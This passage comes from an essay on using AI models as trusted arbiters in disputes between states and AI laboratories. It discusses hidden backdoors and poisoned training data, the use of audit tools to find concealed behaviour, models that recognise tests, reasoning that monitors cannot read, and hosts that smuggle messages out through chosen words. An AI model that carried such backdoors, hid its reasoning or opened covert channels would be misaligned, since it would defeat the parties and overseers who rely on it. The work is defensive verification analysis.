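| 15% | Natural language autoencoder, no training data | 0.27 |
| 22% | Hardest AuditBench models | 0.25 |
| 42% | Pooled agents in the Marks game | 0.20 |
| 59% | Introspection adapter on AuditBench | 0.15 |

So the party needs a search that works about 42% of the time. If the search also wrongly flagged one honest model in five, the value in the last row would rise to 0.18, and the parties would reject those honest models.

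The AuditBench auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed, so an auditor built in late 2026 would probably do better. But the success rates count a behaviour as found if it is among ten guesses, and a real inspector would have to work out which guess was right. A real captor could also test its model with the published tools before offering it as an arbiter.

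### Why inspectors need to know how the model was trained

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. Better tools can't remove this theoretical limit, so the parties also need to know who trained the model and how.

A contractor who supplied some of the training data is a smaller threat than a developer who ran the whole training process and delivered the finished weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a saboteur who can tamper only with the labels on training examples can't achieve the same kind of secrecy. Inspectors who have the weights, and as many examples of the trigger as the saboteur used, can work out the rule behind it. They still have to notice the backdoor and collect the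 examples, which may be the harder part.

Checking the data can also work where questioning fails. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples of their training data for anything worrying. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though it also raised more false alarms.

A developer could show inspectors a clean set of documents after training the model on something else. Warhead inspectors face the same initialization problem, since an accurate record may describe the wrong object. The parties therefore need evidence that the record is complete, and the best evidence would come from both sides supervising the training. It is too late for that with an existing commercial model, and the developer may refuse to disclose the data as a trade secret.

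### Rehearsing against a private copy

Giving a party the weights creates another problem, because the party can run a private copy of the arbiter, test draft after draft of its case, and file the one that wins. Lawyers have always rehearsed in front of colleagues, who can only guess what the judge will think, but a party with a copy of the model can see how the arbiter itself responds to each draft.

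Suppose a party has a weak case, and each new draft has a 5% chance of winning because of some quirk in how the model reads it. The chance that at least one of 50 drafts wins is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The other side may never know, because the winning draft looks like any other.

One safeguard is to allow inspection only on supervised premises, where inspectors can study the weights but not take them away. Both sides could read a log of everything the inspectors typed, which would expose any attempt to rehearse a case on the model. If the inspection took place before any dispute arose, they would have no case to rehearse, although long-standing rivals can often predict what they will fight about.

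Supervision also limits the search. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and a leading model would need far more computing. Inspectors would have to bring their own tools, which the other side would want to check for hidden recorders. They would also have to leave without a copy of the weights, but a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a memory card.

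Another safeguard is to approve several models and choose one at random after both sides have filed. A party that rehearsed would then need a draft that worked on all of them. If five models had unrelated quirks, a draft would have about three chances in ten million of winning with all five. But models tend to share their mistakes. If their quirks overlapped as much as the errors that Kohli measured, about 2% of drafts would win with all five. The chance of finding one would then be 63% after 50 drafts and 98% after 200. Random selection therefore works only if something else limits the number of rehearsals.

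If one side has captured one of the five models, the lottery will pick it 20% of the time, which is the highest risk that the party in the first row of the acceptance table can tolerate. Inspecting five models also costs about five times as much as inspecting one.

The simplest reply is to give both sides the weights and let them both rehearse their arguments on the model. The developer already has a copy, so if it is friendly with one party, secrecy stops only the other from rehearsing. Both sides would have to file at the same time, since whoever filed last could rehearse against the opponent's actual case. Even then, the side with more computing power could try more drafts, and a ruling might depend more on rehearsal than on the facts.

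For a single dispute with high stakes, supervised inspection followed by a late draw seems the best combination, because the draw works only if there are few rehearsals and supervision keeps their number low. Equal access suits cheap, routine disputes better, since few parties to them would pay for hundreds of drafts. Neither arrangement stops a developer from rehearsing on behalf of its own government, so a rival state would still have reason to want a jointly trained model.

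## Running the arbiter inside sealed hardware

Two governments could inspect a model and agree to obey its rulings, yet still not know whether the computer's owner had swapped it for another. They may also want the arbiter to read secrets that they would never show each other or the owner. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that runs code shielded from the machine's owner, is meant to solve both problems.

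### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues, a team from Google and Google DeepMind, would run their AI third party in a sealed environment. Their simplest example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They first agree on four things:

- a model, such as Google's Gemma
- a prompt, which tells the model to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise
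- a limit on inputs, so that A and B must be 32-bit whole numbers
- a limit on outputs, so that only the words "first" and "second" can leave the environment.

Suppose Ana has $3 million and Ben has $5 million. Each sends an encrypted figure into the environment, the model outputs "second", and the environment erases everything. Ana learns that Ben has at least as much as she does, but not how much.

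The proposal depends on three conditions. First, the model must be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one case to the next, so it can't leak a secret later or be biased against a party by an earlier case. This also means the parties would have to submit its earlier rulings as evidence if they wanted it to follow precedent. Second, information must flow only along routes fixed in advance, and the parties must be able to verify that the environment used the agreed model, prompt and limits. Third, the model must be both trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues concede that all three are only partly achievable today.

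Statelessness also creates a risk, because a model without memory can't detect repeated questions. If Ana could keep testing guesses against Ben's stored figure, each answer would halve the range of possible values, and 32 answers would reveal his fortune to the dollar. Something outside the model therefore has to count the questions.

The same design lets an AI hold secrets in escrow and release only one agreed fact. Research groups could each submit a list of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could have the AI read a company's code and learn only whether the company stores personal data unsafely.

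### What cryptography can do without a trusted machine

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without trusting any third party. For example, two companies may want to know how many customer age groups they both target. With five groups, a company that targets the youngest two writes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and one that targets the second and third writes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. A circuit counts the positions where both lists have a 1, in this case one position. The first company encrypts the circuit and its own list. The second runs the encrypted circuit on its own list but can't read the first company's list, and together they decrypt only the count.

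A zero-knowledge proof, which the warhead researchers borrowed for their detectors, only confirms an answer that one party already has.

| Method | What it does | What the parties must trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-party computation | Calculates a joint result from everyone's secrets | Mathematics and, in some versions, that certain parties don't collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows that one party's claim is true | Mathematics |
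| Model in sealed hardware | Answers a question in ordinary language from everyone's secrets | The model, the chip maker and whoever holds the machine |

The cryptographic methods have much firmer guarantees, but they require more computation as the circuit grows. No one can write "did this state breach the treaty?" as a small circuit, so the parties would have to run an entire language model under encryption. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with seven billion weights, which is much smaller than the leading models. At that rate, a ruling of 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days.

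For small, exact problems, cryptography or an ordinary program is the better choice. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old Google model, to check whether the points of a network were coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time, though it was better at writing a program to do the check. Newer models would presumably do better, but an arbiter should still use a program to compare a missile count with a limit.

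### How a chip proves what it has loaded

Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware that a particular program, unaltered, is running on it. It works as follows:

1. The verifier, who could be either party, sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The sealed part of the chip calculates a hash of the code it has loaded. This is a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
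3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key that the hardware protects.
4. The verifier uses the matching public key to check the signature. It also checks that the number is the one it just sent and that the hash is that of the approved program.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old reply. If the owner ran the approved model last week, saved the chip's reply and then switched models, the saved reply would contain last week's number. The chip maker's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

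Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the check must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor and the GPU each produce a report. The GPU releases the session keys only after both reports pass verification.

A successful check shows that a genuine chip loaded the expected code, provided the hardware is sound. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to chip maker AMD's version of the technology, points out that the check doesn't show that the code is correct. It also doesn't show that the approved model is honest, which the search of its weights was meant to test.

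Attestation also doesn't establish where the machine is, so a party could check a genuine machine and then unknowingly send its secrets to another one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the chip's report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. In an arbitration, one side's confidential evidence could end up on its opponent's computer even though every check had passed.

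The parties also need to know what the approved hash stands for. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation in practice requires open weights and open code. If a company kept its model secret, the parties could confirm that the same file ran every time, but not what was in it. A public model could examine the private code inside the sealed environment and report any problems, but Shumailov and colleagues describe this as only a soft guarantee.

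### A working version

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind and tried it on three tasks.

- One party holds a private document and others ask questions about it. A doctor might ask whether a patient's symptoms fit a particular heart condition, without seeing the patient's notes.
- Several parties each hold a private list and learn only which categories their lists share. Two banks could discover that both had flagged accounts belonging to shell companies, without naming any account.
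- Parties put questions to a private database. They get answers without seeing the records, and the operator of the server can't tell which records were relevant.

Duddu and He used three open models with seven to nine billion weights, an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Sealing the machine kept outsiders from reading its memory but did not stop the model from revealing secrets in its answers. They therefore trained the models to resist hostile questions and had another model, Qwen3-8B, check each answer and rewrite any that revealed too much. The table shows how often hostile questions about a private document extracted a secret, either word for word or in disguise.

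| Model | No protection | After training | After training and checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

With full protection, average leakage was at most 5% across all three tasks and every kind of question. That is impressive for a first attempt, but an adversary could ask more than once. If each question had a 5% chance of extracting something, one who asked 20 independent questions would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

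The true rate may also be higher. Duddu and He counted only secrets that an automatic tool had identified beforehand, mainly names, places, dates and contact details, and a military plan might contain other kinds. The judge that looked for disguised leaks was, like the checker, a copy of Qwen3-8B, so a disguise that got past the checker might well have got past the judge too.

The protections reduced the models' accuracy on general questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Most scores on the three tasks changed little, but gemma's score for finding shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. An arbiter that lost that much accuracy might protect secrets better but decide cases less well.

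For questions about a document, the models took two to three seconds to answer, checking for leaks added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4. Attestation added at most 0.13%, plus about a minute at the start to hash the weights. Earlier benchmarks that Duddu and He cite found an overhead of less than 7% for running a model in sealed hardware. These delays would be negligible to parties who now wait weeks for a ruling.

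The database task was much slower because the system reads every record in a fixed order to hide which ones matter. With 80 records, this added 2,567% to the time. An arbiter should read the whole case file anyway, so this precaution would slow it down less.

The system also signs a record of each run that links the hashes of the weights, the instructions, each party's input and the output. A party can use this record to confirm that its own evidence went in unaltered and that the approved model produced the ruling. As with the monitoring stations, a signature doesn't prove that the evidence is true, and Abak (2026) warns in *AIREP* that someone with a valid key can also leave events out.

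### Whose chip, and whose building

Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the chip maker. They also set aside side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. (They did close one such channel, by having the model always generate the same number of tokens so that timing wouldn't reveal the length of an answer.)

These are normal assumptions for a hospital that rents a server, but they are much harder to accept if the chip maker is in the other side's country. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If the US government could make one of them sign a false report, a machine running an American-controlled model could pass every check that Iran or China made. A strong suspicion that this had happened might be enough to make either country refuse the arbiter.

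The two sides could run the case on two machines, each with chips from a different side's country, and accept a ruling only if both machines produce it. Neither side could then forge a ruling alone. But the arrangement would make their secrets less secure, because each side's secrets would pass through the other's chips. Either side could also block an unwelcome ruling by making its own machine produce a different one.

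Physical possession is the other difficulty. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, users have to trust whoever hosts the running machine not to attack the chip physically. In a commercial cloud, the host is usually the company whose software the design treats as untrusted. A cloud company has a reputation to protect and customers who can sue it, but a government that held the machine during a border dispute might have much more to gain by opening it.

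This danger has become far more concrete since the autumn of 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had broken the protections on Intel and AMD servers with an attack called TEE.fail, using equipment costing less than $1,000. In some cases they extracted the secret keys that sign attestation reports, even from fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem, according to SC Media. Two other attacks a month earlier had worked only on servers with an older type of memory, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

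The price of an attack fell again in September 2026, when De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged attestation on Intel's technology with $159 worth of parts, not counting labour and research. An attacker needs only one brief visit to the machine and can do the rest remotely. A backdoored program can then pass as the approved one. *DDRop* lists rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government-compelled access among the ways an attacker might reach the machine.

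Researchers disclosed two more attacks that November, both of which a hostile operator can carry out on its own AMD servers. One, Mior, lets the operator read and change protected data and fake the report of which program is running. The other, Skyfall, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD had released firmware fixes for its processors and planned to send server makers the remaining updates in November and December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

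A state that has to rely on a machine in its rival's building should therefore give an attestation report very little weight. A government can easily afford parts that cost $159, and someone could find a new break between the signing of an agreement and the first dispute. Older hardware also has gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100, the GPU that Duddu and He used, doesn't encrypt its own memory, although Nvidia's next generation does.

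*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a trustworthy organisation endorse the machines it manages, so that a verifier can reject reports from a machine in an attacker's possession. This could work well for two companies. Two hostile states would face the original problem again, since they would need an organisation that both trusted with the keys and the building. That is still easier than finding one both would trust to decide the case, because the host wouldn't need to understand the dispute, and guards and cameras from both sides could watch the machine from the day it arrived.

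### Running the case again

To avoid relying on a single machine, each party can keep a copy of the approved model and a sealed record of every input it received, then rerun the case after the ruling. If someone substituted another model, the outputs will probably differ, and the escrow holder can refuse to pay until the parties find out why.

Until recently, this check could have failed even when everyone was honest, because models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding and to how busy the server is.

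Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Servers usually process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software changes the order of its additions to suit the batch size. Other customers' traffic can therefore slightly change the numbers behind a ruling. This usually makes no difference, but when two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny change can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

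The solution is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *The Unseen Variable*, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. With the fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Consistency made the models slower, but engineers have reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The slowdown still varies a lot between systems, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a case in which a server's output fell by as much as 52%. This matters to a company with millions of users, but an arbiter that hears one case at a time could have a machine to itself, which would keep the batch size constant.

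Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that the parties may not need special software at all. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran ordinary software on rented GPUs and got exactly the same numbers each time, as long as the following stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the versions of the software
- the number format in which the model is stored
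- the way the work is divided among chips
- the batch size.

Most of these are known before the case begins, and recording the batch size adds one number per step. The only true randomness came from software for certain compressed models, and switching to another version removed it.

An exact match is much more valuable than a close one, because a host could use small tolerated differences to smuggle out a message. If the host could choose between two nearly tied words once in every 50 words, a 2,000-word ruling would give it 40 choices, enough to identify a square about 22 metres wide anywhere on Earth. That square could contain a missile whose location the other side had disclosed to the arbiter in confidence. With exact matching, any such choice would show up as a mismatch.

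### Matching results on different chips

Each rival will want to run the check on hardware it trusts, which may not be the hardware that produced the ruling. Many of the new methods don't help with this. *BlockLock* (2026) guarantees identical output only within one fixed hardware and software set-up. *Vosti* (2026) goes further by formally verifying that its software gives repeatable results, but also only for a fixed set-up.

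*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) comes closer. Its method gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU for a model's linear layers, the large multiplications that make up much of its computation. An earlier method only made the final words agree most of the time.

Cankaya instead wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia GPU. It correctly predicted the results of several types of GPU to the last digit. Most of these tests covered separate parts of a small model with four billion weights, though Cankaya also checked one complete pass through it. In principle, a state could run such a program on a processor it had made itself to check an American chip's work. No one has yet shown that the method works on a full ruling by a leading model, and chips from other makers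 would need their own programs.

Imitating a GPU is presumably much slower than using one, so a party might want to check only part of the ruling. Each token can be checked separately, because the record shows all the text that came before it. A few random checks would expose a host that used a different model throughout, as long as the record included the model's internal numbers as well as its words. But if the host changed only one of 2,000 tokens, checking 100 at random would have a 5% chance of catching it. One changed word early in the reasoning could alter the ruling, so in an important case the parties should check every token.

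Rerunning has two other drawbacks. Each side needs the weights, which would let it test its arguments on the model in private. The parties could keep the copies in escrow until both had filed, but once the copies were released, they would need a new model for their next dispute. Each side also needs the complete inputs, including whatever its opponent told the arbiter in confidence. Rerunning therefore suits cases in which both sides have seen all the evidence. If some of the evidence is secret, a third party both sides trust or a second sealed machine has to do the rerun.

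### Proving the run without revealing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove that last difficulty. Whoever ran the model would publish a proof that the approved weights, applied to the evidence the parties had filed, produced this ruling. Either side could check the proof without seeing the other's evidence and without trusting the chip or the building. (Whoever ran the model would still see the evidence, so the secrets would need separate protection.)

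Such proofs, like reruns, need repeatable results, so the work on rounding helps here too. Cankaya reports significant progress in the proofs' performance, but it is unclear how much computation it currently takes to prove a full ruling by a leading model. Duddu and He cite five minutes per token for computing on encrypted inputs, but that is a different task, so the figure doesn't indicate how much computation a proof would take.

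Arbitration can tolerate a slow proof of where an output came from better than most uses of AI can, because a ruling need not always take effect at once. If it took a month, the escrow holder could keep the money until the proof was ready. But in a dispute over a ship that one side was about to board, the parties would have to act on the ruling before then.

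## Proposals for AI referees between rival states and laboratories

Sealed hardware and reruns can show that an approved model produced a ruling, but the parties still have to agree on the rule the model applies. In late 2026, two American AI companies wanted limits on how capable AI may become but disagreed about how to measure capability.

### The dispute over capability limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, started the exchange on 22 November. It gave figures on how well the company's models predict text and argued that developers should base shared safety standards on this measure. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until people could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for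 limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

The measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p

where n is the number of tokens in a test passage, p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and Σ means adding up over the passage. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. At 80% the loss is 0.22. Perplexity, the term OpenAI prefers, is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together. Better models have lower loss, which means that a limit on capability would be a floor on loss.

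Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the reply by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. The two limits in the table are invented.

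| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | If loss may not fall below 0.89 | If the score may not exceed 145 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Barred |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Barred | Allowed |

An honest arbiter would bar GPT-4.5 under one rule and o3, the more capable model, under the other.

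The rule also determines which company has to stop first. Anthropic's unreleased models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. A limit of 180 would have stopped Anthropic's newest models but not GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could fairly object to the comparison, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. In the acceptance condition, the rule sets p, the share each side expects from an honest arbiter.

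Kaplan's second objection is that laboratories could easily game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test passage makes its loss infinite. The model would pass any limit on loss and still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are subtler ones, such as changing how quickly the training program shrinks its adjustments to the model near the end of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so raising it costs a company almost nothing. To lower its capability score, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

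Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain suspicious models briefly to bring out any hidden ability. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, but the change could raise the measured loss.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 10. If one laboratory splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their average losses are 0.5 and 0.4, and a lower limit of 0.45 would stop only the second model. A fairly easy solution is to measure loss per character on a shared test set,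 which Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put together.

The third objection depends on unsettled science. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better in a test for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest (lower is better). But the strongest was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. An arbiter can't settle a disagreement like this by applying a rule, because the two sides need to know whether limiting pretraining reduces risk before they can choose the rule.

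Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. Such a limit might slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability scores of open-weight reasoning models rise about half as fast when perplexity stays the same. It is uncertain whether the leading laboratories' models would follow the same pattern.

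Nobody has appointed a third party. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The nearest thing to a shared referee is a human one. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would test unreleased models with access similar to that of employees.

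### An auditor that forgets what it saw

Rival governments would need much stronger checks than two companies under the same legal system. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to work out how states could check each other's large AI projects (those using thousands of high-end chips for months). An inspector has to confirm that declared projects follow the rules and that there are no undeclared ones.

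Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and each state's intelligence agencies.

If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of exposing a secret training run, the three human layers together would have a 66% chance of exposing it, and all six would have an 88% chance. These combined chances would be lower if one failure could defeat several layers, for instance if a state kept the project secret from everyone except a few loyal staff.

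The network taps create a problem familiar from warhead inspections, because the data they collect could reveal the host's models and code. Baker and colleagues want the analysis to be confidential. An AI auditor could do it and then have its memory erased, in four steps:

1. Both sides approve the auditor model, a question and a short list of permitted answers. They might ask whether the site has trained any model above the agreed limit, and allow only "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".
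2. The auditor runs on a machine inside the facility, with no outside connection and guards from both sides.
3. It reads the site's code, logs and sensor records, and gives one of the permitted answers.
4. The host destroys the machine's memory while the inspector watches.

Erasure is easier to guarantee here than in a distant cloud, because the host can shred the memory chips. The inspector gets a far more thorough examination than the host would allow a human visitor.

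The inspector's main worry is that the host will show the auditor false records. Network taps and power sensors that both sides have checked make this harder, because false records would have to match the data traffic and electricity use. But the auditor can't examine data centres that the host keeps secret, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for them.

Erasure also destroys the evidence. If the auditor answers "yes" and the host insists that this is a mistake, nobody can check what the auditor examined. The two sides could leave an encrypted copy of the records in the facility until the deadline for challenges, with each holding half of the key. A different model could then repeat the audit. This would carry some risk for the host, because a full copy of its secrets would exist for those few weeks.

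### A data centre that both sides trust

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes another way to check declared projects, called compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the host can account for 6.9 million of them, only 300,000 remain, too few to hide a forbidden training run that needs 2 million.

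The inspector has to check that the declared work is real, and could do this by rerunning part of it. A training record would include the data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The inspector would pick a checkpoint, repeat the training from there to the next one, and compare the result with the record. Since this exposes the host's data and methods, Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

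As with audits of rulings, random checks are good at exposing large frauds but will probably miss a single false stretch. Missing one may be acceptable in compute accounting, because it hides very little work, but not when checking an arbiter, because a little extra training could plant a backdoor.

A successful rerun shows that the recorded data and code produce the declared weights, but the data could still be harmful. A document that teaches the model to favour one side will have the same effect when the inspector repeats the training. Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem how to detect data and code designed to fool a partial rerun.

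### Training one arbiter together

Two governments could train an arbiter together at the same kind of site, adapting the secure joint construction that Wei Dai proposed for AIs. Both would have to supervise every stage, because either government could corrupt the model at any point.

| Stage | How one side could cheat | What both sides must supervise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and sample rulings | Write examples that favour its usual position | Every example, with a right to strike any of them |
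| Text for pretraining | Add documents that teach a hidden loyalty | The sources, the filtering and a fingerprint of the final collection |
| Code and compilers | Add instructions that the reviewed code does not contain | A line-by-line review, and a separate build by each side |
| Starting weights and order of the data | Choose "random" numbers that suit its purpose | A random number from each side, which the software combines |
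| Pretraining | Alter the weights between checkpoints | The machines, and a complete rerun on each side's own chips |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward rulings that favour it | Every practice task and every program that scores answers |
| Final weights | Swap the file, or alter it while compressing it for use | A fingerprint that both sign, and its match with the file in the sealed machine |

Each side should hand over a fingerprint of its random number before either reveals its number. Otherwise, the side that revealed its number last could choose one that produced the combination it wanted.

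Reinforcement learning may be the hardest stage to supervise. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan warns that intensive training can magnify the effect of a flaw in just one. Faulty environments contributed to some of the company's recent incidents. Rival governments would have to look for deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Two complete runs, one on each side's chips, would cost $280 million, which a large state could easily afford. But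 the shared site would have to be far bigger than the small trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues have in mind. (McCandlish's statement also reveals a weakness in compute limits. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to identify the most advanced models, so an arbiter that applied this threshold faithfully would miss many of them.)

Joint training would also harm the side with the better laboratory by revealing its methods to its rival. That side would probably insist on using only methods that were already public, which would make the arbiter weaker than the models each side kept for itself. Each side could then use its stronger models to search for arguments that were wrong but likely to convince the arbiter.

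Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how close the various mechanisms were in November 2024.

| Mechanism | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Inspectors visit data centres and count chips | Possible immediately, if states grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Likely to be effective, with strong precedents |
| A secure processor beside each AI chip, to check or restrict its work | One version designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips |
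| Partial reruns in a mutually trusted data centre | Difficult, and work must begin early |
| AI agents that refuse to violate international agreements | Probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, perhaps extremely difficult for later ones |
| A mutually trusted AI that evaluates other models | Depends on favourable developments in AI |

They judged that most of the mechanisms needed years of research, though physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but thought states could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers had made substantial progress. They thought the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

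### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* develops the idea that each state would build its own AI agents, which would obey the state's orders but refuse any that would breach a particular treaty.

Suppose a treaty allows each side 500 missile launchers. An officer tells a logistics agent to deploy one more, the agent finds that 500 are already in place, and it refuses. With a shared arbiter, the state would deploy the launcher, its rival would complain, and the arbiter would rule on the complaint. Treaty-following agents are meant to prevent the breach, and neither state has to submit to a machine that someone else might have captured. The agents also avoid the compliance problem, because no losing party has to be persuaded to obey.

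The rival still has to believe that the agents work this way. Attestation, despite its known weaknesses, could show which model is running on a declared machine. But a state could keep other agents without the restriction, or have soldiers move the launcher instead. The proposal also does not cover agents that belong to companies, so a government might be able to use a contractor's agents.

Even two honest states would need an agreed interpreter. If their treaty limited pretraining but not reinforcement learning, laboratories might move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, as Kaplan warns. One state's agents might treat this as pretraining and refuse to do it, while the other's went ahead. Both would be following the treaty as they understood it, and each state would have some reason to call the other's agents defective.

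Withdrawal is even harder to interpret. If India had been using AI agents bound by the Indus Waters Treaty when it declared the treaty "in abeyance" in April 2025, the agents would have had to decide whether the declaration released them. India would have said it did, but the Court of Arbitration ruled that the declaration did not end the court's jurisdiction.

*Treaty-Following AI* considers two complementary ways to handle such questions. Agents could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreting a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. That narrows the possible readings, but lawyers who apply the convention still regularly disagree. States could also write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up an arbitral or judicial body to apply them. The proposal would also extend the existing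 rules on state responsibility to make each state legally responsible for its agents' actions, so an injured state would know whom to bring its claim against.

AI agents that follow a treaty would leave fewer disputes for an arbiter, but each ruling could have greater effect. An agent that is unsure whether the treaty allows an order might need an answer within minutes, which only an AI interpreter could provide. If one side had captured that interpreter, a single false reading could make all the other side's agents stop work during a crisis. A state could protect itself by letting the interpreter rule only on the order in question. Any general reading of the treaty would take effect only after both governments confirmed it.

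### What to publish and what to keep secret

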